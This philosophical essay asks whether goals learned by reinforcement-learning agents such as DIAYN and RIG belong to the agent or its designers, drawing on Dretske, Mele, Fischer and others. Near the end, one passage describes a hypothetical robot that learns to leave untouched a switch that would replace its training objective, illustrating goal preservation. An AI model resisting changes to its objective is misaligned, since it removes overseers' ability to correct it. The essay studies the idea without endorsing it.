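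A rat in a training box gets food by pressing a lever when a light is on. A state of its brain, C, indicates that the light is on, but at first C has no effect on the rat's paws. After the rat has pressed the lever a few times with the light on and received food, C begins to cause pressing. The rat's learning makes this connection without an engineer. If C had not gone with the light, pressing while in state C would not have brought food reliably, and the connection would not have formed. So C gained control of the movement because of what it indicated to this rat. Dretske holds that C thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and that C represents the light by having this function.

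The philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed Dretske on why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. An easy answer is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, finds that answer unsatisfying by itself and suggests that Russell and Norvig's kind of autonomy might supply some of the missing justification. Their idea fits well with Dretske's because they ask how much an agent depends on its designer's knowledge, and he describes how a state can come to guide behaviour without depending on anyone else's knowledge.

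### A skill code and an imagined goal

Neither Dretske nor these commentators discuss learned goal spaces, so applying the argument to them takes some interpretation. Take a DIAYN robot whose code 3 ends up standing for running backwards. The code can't play the part of the rat's state C, because the program draws it at random before the robot moves, and so it indicates nothing about the world. The better candidate is inside the discriminator:

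1. Early in training, some pattern of activity in the discriminator happens to go with backward movement. It has no special connection to the answer "3".
2. The robot happens to drift backwards slightly more often under code 3 than under the other codes.
3. Training compares the discriminator's guesses with the code that was actually running, and strengthens the connection from the pattern to "3". A pattern that had nothing to do with movement would have been equally active under every code and gained no such influence.
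4. The pattern now raises the reward for moving backwards under code 3, and the policy learns to run backwards.

An engineer could have written a rule that rewards code 3 whenever the velocity is negative. That rule would exist partly because the engineer knew that a certain sensor measures velocity. In DIAYN, the rule exists because of which code the pattern indicated while this robot was training. In another run, a similar pattern might have become connected to code 7.

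The policy resembles the rat even more closely. Suppose some activity in the policy network occurs when the body tips forward. If pushing off with the front leg then keeps the robot running backwards, and so earns reward, that activity comes to control the leg. Tipping corresponds to the light, the push to the lever press, and the reward to the food.

RIG is a less clear case. Suppose the goal code (1.0, 0.2) decodes into a picture with the puck near the left edge. Encoder activity that correlates with the puck's position came to influence the code because it helped the decoder reconstruct pictures. This resembles DIAYN's discriminator. But Nair and colleagues chose to compute the reward from the distance between codes, because they expected similar codes to indicate similar scenes. That step has the same structure as the thermostat. DIAYN's designers did the same when they wrote the formula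 that turns the discriminator's guess into a reward. In both methods, training determines what the internal states indicate, and the designers decided to base the reward on those states.

Imagined goals raise a further difficulty. RIG may draw a code that no picture has ever produced, so that code has no history in which it could have acquired a meaning. Only the network's general way of using the two numbers has such a history. At most, then, the arm's learning gives it a system of possible goals, from which RIG picks one at random.

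Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, raises a related objection to the original theory. A belief that someone has insulted you may lead you to shout, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else you believe and want. Reinforcing a connection between one state and one movement can't account for this, and Ludwig doubts that anything else could within Dretske's framework. A goal-conditioned policy might, because the same activity indicating the puck's position leads to different pushes under different goals, and training adjusts the network for all of these goals together.

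### Does the code mean anything definite?

If a goal belongs to the agent because the agent's history gave it a meaning, that history has to determine what the goal means. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, doubts that it can. Suppose an experimenter closes a switch that turns on a light and closes a second switch, which makes a lever work. The rat's state C indicates that the light is on, that each switch is closed and that pressing the lever will now bring food. Stich sees no principled way to decide which of these C has the function of indicating.

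The robot has the same problem. If a gust of wind pushes it backwards while it stands still under code 3, the discriminator might give code 3 a probability of 0.9. That output is right if the code means "move backwards" and wrong if it means "run backwards". The probability and the reward are both definite, but there was no wind during training, so nothing in the robot's history determines whether the discriminator got this case right. If an engineer had written the goal by hand, one could at least ask them which meaning they intended.

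Ludwig has another objection, which I think does less damage to the case for ownership.

By the time C has the function of indicating something, it already controls the movement. So C's meaning comes too late to explain the connection between C and the movement, which is explained by what C indicated beforehand. This is a serious problem for Dretske, who wanted meaning itself to explain behaviour. For authorship, though, it may be enough that the robot's own history explains the connection.

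Even if Dretske's account works, it may not establish much. Lockery and Stich conclude that the account fits well with what biologists know about animal conditioning but is a poor model of human thought. Code 3 would then be the robot's own in roughly the sense that pressing the lever is the rat's own.

### Butlin on functions and goals

Butlin accepts the requirement of learning but argues that Dretske's conditions count too many systems as agents. AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Training gave a pattern of activity in the network control over the answer "panda" because that pattern correlates with pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything, and having a function doesn't make it an agent any more than it makes a heart one.

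AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which the network is given the correct label after each guess, and its guess has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward and a new situation, and the new situation depends partly on what the agent did. The agent therefore has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward.

For example, an arm may have to move its hand around the puck before it can push it towards the goal. Suppose this detour lowers the reward from −0.5 to −0.7 for two steps, and the arm then gets −0.1 for each of the next eight. Ignoring discounting, the total is −2.2, compared with −5 for staying put for all ten steps. Reinforcement learning can pass credit for the later rewards back to the detour, so the arm comes to make it because of what it leads to.

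Butlin treats sensitivity to *instrumental value* as the mark of agency. An agent must learn to produce some of its outputs selectively, and this learning must respond to how outputs affect later inputs, in a way that promotes reward over a whole episode. A part of a system gets a function when learning preserves that part because of its effects. A goal belongs to the whole system, because only the whole system interacts with its surroundings over an episode.

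History matters as much for Butlin as it does for Dretske. Suppose engineers record what a trained agent does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The copy behaves identically, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because it was never trained on the consequences of its own actions. A trained agent whose learning has been switched off still counts as an agent on this view, because it learned its behaviour from such consequences.

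Butlin sets aside unsupervised learning, which trains RIG's encoder. DIAYN's discriminator is trained by supervised learning, and the correct answer is the code of the skill that was running. If we extend Butlin's account to DIAYN, the network that determines what counts as success has only a function, and the robot as a whole has goals because reinforcement learning trained its policy.

On Butlin's account, having goals is also separate from learning a goal space, and a system can do either without the other. An arm trained by reinforcement learning on a hand-written rectangle of targets has goals in Butlin's sense, even though an engineer wrote all of them. Péré and colleagues' program learned its goal space, but it chose one complete movement per attempt. If the scene resets between attempts, no movement affects the next situation, and the program resembles a solver for slot-machine problems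 (*multi-armed bandits*). Butlin says such solvers are not generally agents. Butlin's argument supports calling RIG and DIAYN agents, but it doesn't settle who authored their goals.

Planning might bring an agent closer to owning its goals. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) suggests that it may be reasonable to say agents act for reasons when they search ahead with a model of their environment. DADS seems to qualify, because it uses its prediction network to compare sequences of skills. Dung replies that acting for reasons in the traditional sense may also require an agent to reflect on its reasons and approve or reject them. DADS has no way to reconsider the scores it uses to reject plans.

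### Particular goals and the objective behind them

Dretske's theory also covers desire, and this part of it weakens the case for ownership. As Ludwig explains, a "pure desire" for some result is the tendency to connect a state with a movement when the movement brings that result. The rat's pure desire is for food. It learns to press the lever, but the training doesn't teach it to want food.

By the same reasoning, a DIAYN robot's pure desire would be for states in which the discriminator recognises its skill, and a RIG arm's would be for a short distance between codes. The designers wrote both into the program. Learning explains why code 3 stands for running backwards and why the legs move as they do, but not why the robot develops many distinguishable skills instead of perfecting one, or why the arm tries to reach its goals at all. If a robot damaged itself a little every time it did a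 flip, DIAYN would go on rewarding the flip however much experience the robot gained, unless the damage made the flip harder to recognise or perform.

These explanations are compatible, because what counts as a structuring cause depends on what one is trying to explain. In Dretske's example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. In DIAYN, drawing code 3 triggers a backward run, and the trained network is why this code produces running and not a flip. The designers' objective, in turn, is why training produced a network with distinguishable skills.

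Someone who thinks learned goals are the agent's own can accept all this and reply that an agent can own a goal without owning the objective that produced it. Rats did not choose to like food, and people did not choose most of what they find rewarding. Butlin notes that the capacity to learn always comes from natural selection or from design. If an agent had to own the source of a goal to own the goal, it would also have to own the source of that source, and so on, and no animal would own any goal.

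This reply seems to defeat the argument that a goal can't be the robot's own simply because a designer wrote the objective, though it leaves open whether it matters that a designer, unlike evolution, had a purpose in mind. It doesn't show that the robot does own the goal, and DIAYN gives a specific reason for doubt, which is that the robot never holds on to a goal while it is still learning. A code's meaning can drift during training, and nothing in the robot favours keeping the old goal. The meaning becomes fixed only when training stops, and after that experience can't change it.

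On a stricter view, this counts against the robot. According to *Recipes for the Simple-Minded*, a dissertation on how minds come to represent things, a subject must be able to get things right or wrong by standards that it itself acknowledges. A discriminator whose outputs change with the robot's behaviour hardly provides such a standard.

### Does it matter that nobody predicted the goal?

Eysenbach and colleagues could not have listed the half-cheetah's skills before training it. This may suggest that the skills came from the robot, if a designer is unlikely to have put in something they did not foresee.

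A goal doesn't become the agent's own just because the designer couldn't predict it, since the effects of a random seed are unpredictable too. If a robot learns 50 skills and chance decides their numbering, there are about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible numberings, or 214 bits of uncertainty. No designer could guess the result, but nobody would call the robot its author, and the numbering makes no difference to what the robot can do. The same goes for a seed that decides whether two skills divide a square room into left and right halves or top and bottom halves.

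An agent's goal can be predictable and still be its own. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* gives the example of a cat that has developed a liking for pushing things off tables. Its owners can anticipate this and learn to put their mugs away. On the paper's account, the habit is still the cat's own because it comes from what that individual cat has experienced and learned.

A designer might even foresee what a state will come to mean. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, suggests giving a machine states that are "destined" to acquire specific, predictable meanings once it interacts with its surroundings. RIG on a bare table comes close to this, since anyone could guess that its code would record the puck's position. The code would still get its meaning through training, so on Dretske's account that meaning would be the machine's own even if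 the designer predicted it.

Predictability also depends on how much the designers know. With the seed and an exact copy of the simulator, they could run the training in advance and list every skill. The robot would still learn the same skills in the same way, but the results would surprise no one. If its goals would otherwise be its own, it is hard to see how running the training on another computer first could change that.

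The designers' surprise can still be useful evidence, depending on what they did not know. Suppose a robot learns to keep to one side of a room because of a low ridge in the floor that the designers had overlooked. They can check this by removing the ridge and training again with the same seed. If the skill disappears, it depended on something the robot encountered and the designers did not know about, which is the kind of independence Russell and Norvig describe. If the skill survives and only a new seed removes it, the surprise came from the random numbers.

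## Does the designer who fixed the architecture and objective remain the author?

A designer who could predict everything a robot will learn could also choose the starting conditions that lead to the goals she wants. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined someone with this power over a human being, and used the case in an argument about free will. Others have since applied his ideas to robots. None of the philosophers in this debate discusses RIG, Skew-Fit or DIAYN, so applying their arguments to these methods goes beyond what they wrote.

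### Diana and Ernie

Mele's story, as Kearns quotes it in *Aborting the zygote argument* (2011), takes place in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out that a fertilised egg, or zygote, with a particular arrangement of atoms will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about, so she assembles that zygote inside a woman, Mary. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks the matter over, judges that the act is best and does it. He is sane, well informed and self-controlled.

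Mele's argument has two premises. The first is that Ernie is not free or responsible for anything, because of how his zygote came about. The second is that Ernie's origin does not differ in any relevant way from that of any normal person in a deterministic universe. If both are true, determinism rules out free will for everyone. Mele is undecided about the first premise, as Fischer notes in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011).

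Only the first premise matters for the authorship of goals. It reflects the idea that a choice isn't really Ernie's if someone else arranged for him to make it, however carefully he deliberates. A robot's designer picks the network, the inputs and the training objective, so by the same reasoning the robot's goals don't seem to be its own.

### Values that a robot can't give up

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), argue that a robot's origin undermines its autonomy. They grant that engineers may one day build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values, but argue that even these robots might not be responsible for what they do, because of how they acquired those capacities.

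The argument draws on another of Mele's cases. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as Ann does and, on reflection, approves of her new life. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are now alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have her values.

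On Mele's account, people don't authentically hold a value if it is *compelled*. A value is compelled only if they can't get rid of it and didn't arrange that themselves. It can be compelled from the start, as when a devil creates someone with fixed values.

According to Hakli and Mäkelä, robots that learn are in this position too. Without an objective, such as a reward function, a robot would have no motivation to learn or do anything else. Engineers supply the objective, the robot can't drop it, and it guides everything the robot learns afterwards. They conclude that it doesn't matter whether the robot learns or follows a complete program.

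In DIAYN, the compelled value would be the preference for distinguishable behaviour, and the half-cheetah's flip depends on that preference. The half-cheetah is in one respect worse off than Ernie, because Mele stipulates that Ernie's act doesn't stem from any value he is unable to give up.

Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, makes a similar point about reinforcement learning in general. Suppose an agent's reward is 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. It may end up with grapes by accident or through ignorance, but if it knows where its actions lead and makes no mistakes, it will always choose the cheese. Learning can't reverse the two rewards, because it uses them to measure success.

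Sripada argues that if a system learns its reward function, a fixed higher-level objective determines which reward functions it will favour. This would answer the apparent counterexample of DIAYN, whose reward changes as the discriminator learns. DIAYN's higher-level objective is mutual information plus a bonus for random actions. In RIG, retraining the image model changes the rewards but not the image model's loss or the distance formula.

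Sripada also rejects the comparison between agents with different rewards, who might converge on the right aims through experience, and people with different initial beliefs, who can come to agree if they see enough evidence. In Sripada's view, evidence changes the beliefs but not the standard of accuracy by which we judge them, and the reward function corresponds to that standard. Similarly, in Skew-Fit's theorem, the effect of the arm's early habits fades, but the aim of uniform coverage doesn't change.

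It is less clear that design itself undermines responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä add that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. De Marco and Cyr describe such a case in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024). A freak electromagnetic storm gives a gentle woman called Natalie a killer's values overnight, and she commits a murder. If she isn't responsible for it, the reason can't be that somebody designed her. By the same standard, a drive that evolution gave people would be compelled if they couldn't give it up.

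Hakli and Mäkelä's example of an autonomous person is a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he starts to question what he is doing, rejects nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. Like a robot's objective, his first values came from someone else, but he was able to drop them. Their argument therefore gives good grounds for denying that a robot owns its objective, but weaker grounds for treating the designer as the author of every goal the robot later learns.

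Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, rejects their conclusion altogether, arguing that a designed agent can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility.

### Two replies to Mele

Kearns asks which feature of Ernie's origin is supposed to make him unfree. One answer is that earlier events determined all his actions, but that makes the argument circular. Another is that determinism and Diana's manipulation together make him unfree, but then determinism alone is not enough, and ordinary people may be free.

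The remaining possibility is that the manipulation alone makes Ernie unfree. To test this, Kearns moves Diana to a universe that isn't deterministic. Every few seconds there is a small chance that Ernie will become incapacitated, but this never happens and he does everything she planned. Kearns doubts that this Ernie is obviously unfree. Even if he is, Mele's reason for comparing him with everyone else no longer applies, because it relied on the past and the laws of nature determining what each of them does.

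This reply disputes the inference from Ernie's case to ours, so it gives little support to the claim that a robot authors its own goals. Kearns says that people who believe in free will don't have to decide whether Ernie is free. Someone who thinks that designers author their robots' goals can accept the whole reply and add that being designed is what sets robots apart from people.

Fischer challenges the first premise instead. He imagines that Ernie's parents, John and Mary, conceive him by accident while using contraception. The contraception clearly has no bearing on whether Ernie is responsible for something he does at thirty. Fischer then changes the story in stages, so that the couple want a baby, then have detailed hopes for him, and finally conceive him at a particular moment because they believe, and intend, that this will lead him to perform the act. None of these changes seems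 to affect Ernie's responsibility, yet by the end his parents have the same intention as Diana. We may conclude that Ernie isn't responsible if we start with Diana, but that he is if we start with the contraception. Fischer calls this a stalemate, because the argument includes no reason to prefer either starting point.

His defence covers only agents who otherwise meet the conditions for acting freely, such as responding suitably to reasons, and he doesn't claim that robots do. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), he agrees with Mele that responsibility depends on history.

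In another of Fischer's cases, a random-number generator at a clinic determines whether Mary or another woman receives a zygote, and a machine with no plans for the future implants it. Fischer then replaces the machine with Diana, who has detailed plans for Ernie, and leaves everything else the same. Again, he can't see how this would change Ernie's responsibility.

Random seeds allow a similar comparison for robots. Suppose that one half-cheetah in twenty learns to flip. One designer trains a single robot with a randomly chosen seed, and it happens to learn to flip. A second designer wants a flip, so she trains robots with different seeds until one learns it. If she trains up to 60, her chance of success is about 95%. Suppose also that both designers end up with the same seed, and so have identical robots with identical training histories.

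If Fischer is right about Ernie, the designers' different intentions don't affect what either robot could be responsible for. But the second designer's search helps explain why her robot can flip, while the first designer got a robot that can flip only by luck. If an author is whoever accounts for which goals a space contains, the second designer has a better claim, even though the robots are identical inside.

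Someone can therefore be responsible for an act without fully being its author. De Marco and Cyr report that Fischer similarly suggested in 2017 that our intuitions about manipulated people respond to their lack of autonomy, and that people can be responsible without being autonomous. Ernie could then be fully responsible for an act that is less his own than it would have been without Diana.

### A designer who doesn't know what she will get

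DIAYN's designers are more like the designer who trained a single robot. Unlike Diana, they had no particular result in mind, such as a flip.

Kearns offers two variants of the story that come closer. In one, only Diana could fully predict Ernie's actions, but she doesn't predict them or plan his life. In the other, she miscalculates, and his life is nothing like the one she intended. Kearns thinks only someone already convinced that determinism rules out freedom would call Ernie unfree in either case. DIAYN resembles the first variant, while Klemsdal and colleagues' half-cheetah, with its many useless poses, is more like the second.

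So the flip doesn't belong to DIAYN's designers the way Ernie's act might belong to Diana. But they did plan for the robot to have many skills that an observer could tell apart, and they took steps to secure this, such as giving every skill the same amount of practice. A closer comparison would be a Diana who makes sure that Ernie takes up fifty very different hobbies but doesn't care which. Her plan would explain why he has so many hobbies, but if he fences, that may be because there is a fencing club near his school.

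The original Diana probably couldn't exist. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* (2023), argue that nobody could make the prediction she relies on in a universe with laws like ours, even a deterministic one. Information can't travel faster than light, so when Diana assembles the zygote she can't know about everything that will affect Ernie over the next thirty years. In their example, a row of 5,000 dominoes takes 500 seconds to fall and should then switch on a New Year sign. A solar flare leaves the sun just as the first domino topples, and its radiation arrives 500 seconds later and disables the switch. Nobody on Earth could have known about the flare when the dominoes started to fall.

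This limit applies to a real arm pushing a real puck, but hardly to a simulated half-cheetah, since nothing outside the program affects its training. The designer who searches through seeds can therefore do for a simulated robot what Deery and Nahmias think nobody could do for a person.

### Which cause is the source?

*Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* (Tierney and Glick, 2020) explains and criticises Deery and Nahmias's proposal for identifying the source of an action among its many causes. The proposal is illustrated by two men, Danny and Manny, who each find a wallet containing $500 and decide to keep the money. Danny had ordinary parents, but Diana created Manny so that he would keep the money. Each man's decision is a cause of the theft, because he would have left the money alone if he had decided differently.

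The *causal source* is the cause with the strongest "invariance" relation to the outcome. One cause beats another if it meets two conditions, which Tierney and Glick call reliability and stability:

- **Reliability:** with the circumstances held fixed, the relation predicts the outcome under a wider range of changes to the cause.
- **Stability:** the relation predicts the outcome across a wider range of changes to the circumstances.

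If a police officer appeared, Manny might not go through with his decision. Diana's decision would still lead to the theft, because she would have taken the officer into account when she made Manny. She is therefore the source of Manny's theft, while Danny is the source of his own.

Tierney and Glick note that the account is meant to apply to causes in general. For a learned goal space, the main candidates are the training objective, the agent's experience and the seed. Which one qualifies depends on what we want to explain. For example, a DIAYN agent might have two skills in a long hall divided lengthwise by a wall, where the best solution is for each skill to stay on its own side.

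| Fact about the goal space | Best candidate | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can produce two skills that are easy to tell apart | The objective | This should hold in many rooms and with many seeds |
| The skills divide along the wall | The room, and the experience the agent gets there | Without the wall, the best division runs across the hall |
| Code 1 stands for the left side of the wall | The seed | Another seed may swap the codes, while the objective and the room favour neither side |

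The middle row is less certain than the others because the link between the wall and the skills depends on the objective and the discriminator's input. But different room layouts lead to different divisions, so the room predicts the particular division better than the objective does.

The half-cheetah's flip is harder to classify. The objective clearly mattered, since DADS discouraged flips, and the body also mattered, since the ant learned other movements with DIAYN. But if everything else stays the same, each seed produces one exact set of skills. This makes the seed very reliable but not very stable, since a small change in floor friction could lead the same seed to a different set. The objective is more stable, but we can predict from it only that the skills will be distinguishable, not that one will be a flip.

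Tierney and Glick raise this kind of conflict as their main objection. In their example, a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin's decision is more reliable, because the assassin can choose among many times and methods that would all lead to the murder. The boss's decision is more stable. Someone killing for practice might give up if it rained, but a hired killer would carry on, and if the first assassin failed, the boss could hire another. The account leaves open which condition should take priority.

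Each way of settling the conflict has a problem. If a source has to be the strongest on both conditions, the murder has no source. If stability takes priority, a pothole could be the source of a crash and a distracted driver would escape responsibility. If being strongest on either condition is enough, the boss and the assassin both count, which seems right, but Manny is then also a source of his theft, and we can no longer distinguish him from Danny.

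That last drawback matters for a reply to Mele, because the reply needs the difference. It matters much less for authorship, because a goal space can have more than one source. The designer's objective, the robot's body and the robot's experience could all be sources of the flip. The seed might be one too, but as with the pothole, nobody would hold it responsible or call it an author.

Deery and Nahmias also accept that if Diana couldn't ensure the theft, she might not be its source, and Manny could then be responsible for it. By that standard, DIAYN's designers weren't the source of the flip in the way Diana is the source of the theft, because they took no steps to ensure that a flip would appear. The designer who keeps trying seeds is much closer to Diana's position, because if she moved to a simulator with a slightly different floor, she could search again and probably find another robot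 that flips.

### Judging and revising goals

In all these arguments, who authored a goal depends on how the goal arose. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt disagreed with this approach, at least for people. In a passage that De Marco and Cyr quote, he writes that how autonomous and free a choice is does "not depend on the origin of the conditions" behind it. It depends on whether people identify with the motives they act on. According to a passage quoted in *Moral Responsibility*, he also considered the cause of that identification irrelevant. On this view, Beth's new life can be her own because she approves of it, even though she judges it by values that brainwashers gave her.

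Gerald Dworkin, whom Hakli and Mäkelä quote, also defines autonomy in terms of reflection. He describes it as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either identify with them or change them in light of higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want.

RIG, Skew-Fit and DIAYN all fail this test. None of them can evaluate or change its training objective, and they can hardly evaluate individual goals either. RIG and DIAYN sample their goals at random, and DIAYN's discriminator doesn't distinguish useful skills from useless ones.

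Skew-Fit comes a little closer, because its bias towards rare states resembles a preference about what to pursue. But if the arm once jammed the puck under its gripper, that scene would get a high weight as a possible goal because it was rare. No part of the program could reject that goal as pointless or determine that rarity was the wrong standard.

For these three methods, the dispute about origins makes little practical difference. On Mele's account, the robots don't own their objectives because they can't give them up, and on Frankfurt's, because they can't endorse them. The two accounts would differ on a more advanced robot that could examine the objective its engineers gave it and approve of it. On Frankfurt's account, the objective would then be the robot's own. Hakli and Mäkelä would still object if the robot couldn't abandon it.

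Totschnig, in *Fully autonomous AI*, requires more than approval for autonomy. Researchers in robotics usually call a machine autonomous if it can pursue a fixed goal without human guidance. Philosophers, following Kant, more often use the word for the ability to decide one's own goal or principle. Totschnig calls this "full autonomy" and says that an agent with a predetermined, unchangeable goal doesn't have it.

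Many writers on the risks of AI think that no artificial agent could choose to change its final goal, because changing a goal is a bad way to achieve it. A hypothetical DIAYN robot with four skills illustrates the reasoning. It has a switch that replaces its objective with one for perfecting a single run. After the switch, every skill code would lead to the same run, so the discriminator could only guess which skill was running, and the robot's reward under the old objective would fall from 1.28 per step to 0. Training on the old reward would therefore teach the robot to leave the switch alone.

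Totschnig replies that this view rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values. He argues that an artificial intelligence that develops a general understanding of the world and of itself may well change its final goal, though he doesn't claim that anyone can build one today. RIG, Skew-Fit and DIAYN are far from such a system. Their actions move a hand, a body or its joints, but don't affect the training objective. Even when the meaning of a DIAYN code drifts during training, the robot's final goal stays the same.

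### Who has authority over the agent?

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) defines autonomy by whether anyone holds a *mandate* over the agent, not by where its goals came from or whether it can revise them. A mandate is a record that a person creates, and can revoke, authorising the agent to act on their behalf. An agent with a mandate is "delegated", and one without is "autonomous", even if its goals came from how it was built or trained. An owner's power to switch an agent off is not a mandate. On this definition, a self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, while a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous.

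The game-playing program is Ferreira's own example, and a DIAYN robot in training seems similar. The robot's designers wrote the objective and can stop it, but they don't give it a task to carry out for them. RIG's arm is in much the same position while it practises imagined goals. When someone gives it a picture showing where to put the puck, that person has authorised a task and the arm becomes delegated, though it still uses the same learned goal space.

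The line between a mandate and a mere setting isn't perfectly sharp. Ferreira counts the temperature someone sets on a thermostat as a minimal mandate, because it gives the device a task. A setting that only adjusts a service doesn't count if the behaviour still comes from the designer's objectives. DIAYN's designers arguably did assign a task, which was to find many distinguishable skills.

The robot may not qualify for either label. Ferreira applies them only to agents, which must have five elements at least in part, including lasting commitments and some assessment of what matters in the current situation. A DIAYN robot keeps one code for an episode and then receives another at random, so it is doubtful that it has lasting commitments. Without them, it would be an "unmandated system" rather than an agent.

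Whichever label fits, it shows who is entitled to direct the robot, not who determined the goals it can pursue. Ferreira says that an agent is autonomous if its owner writes its goals when creating it and then gives up all authority over how it pursues them. An engineer could therefore specify every target on the table by hand, and the arm would still be autonomous once the engineer gave up all control over it.
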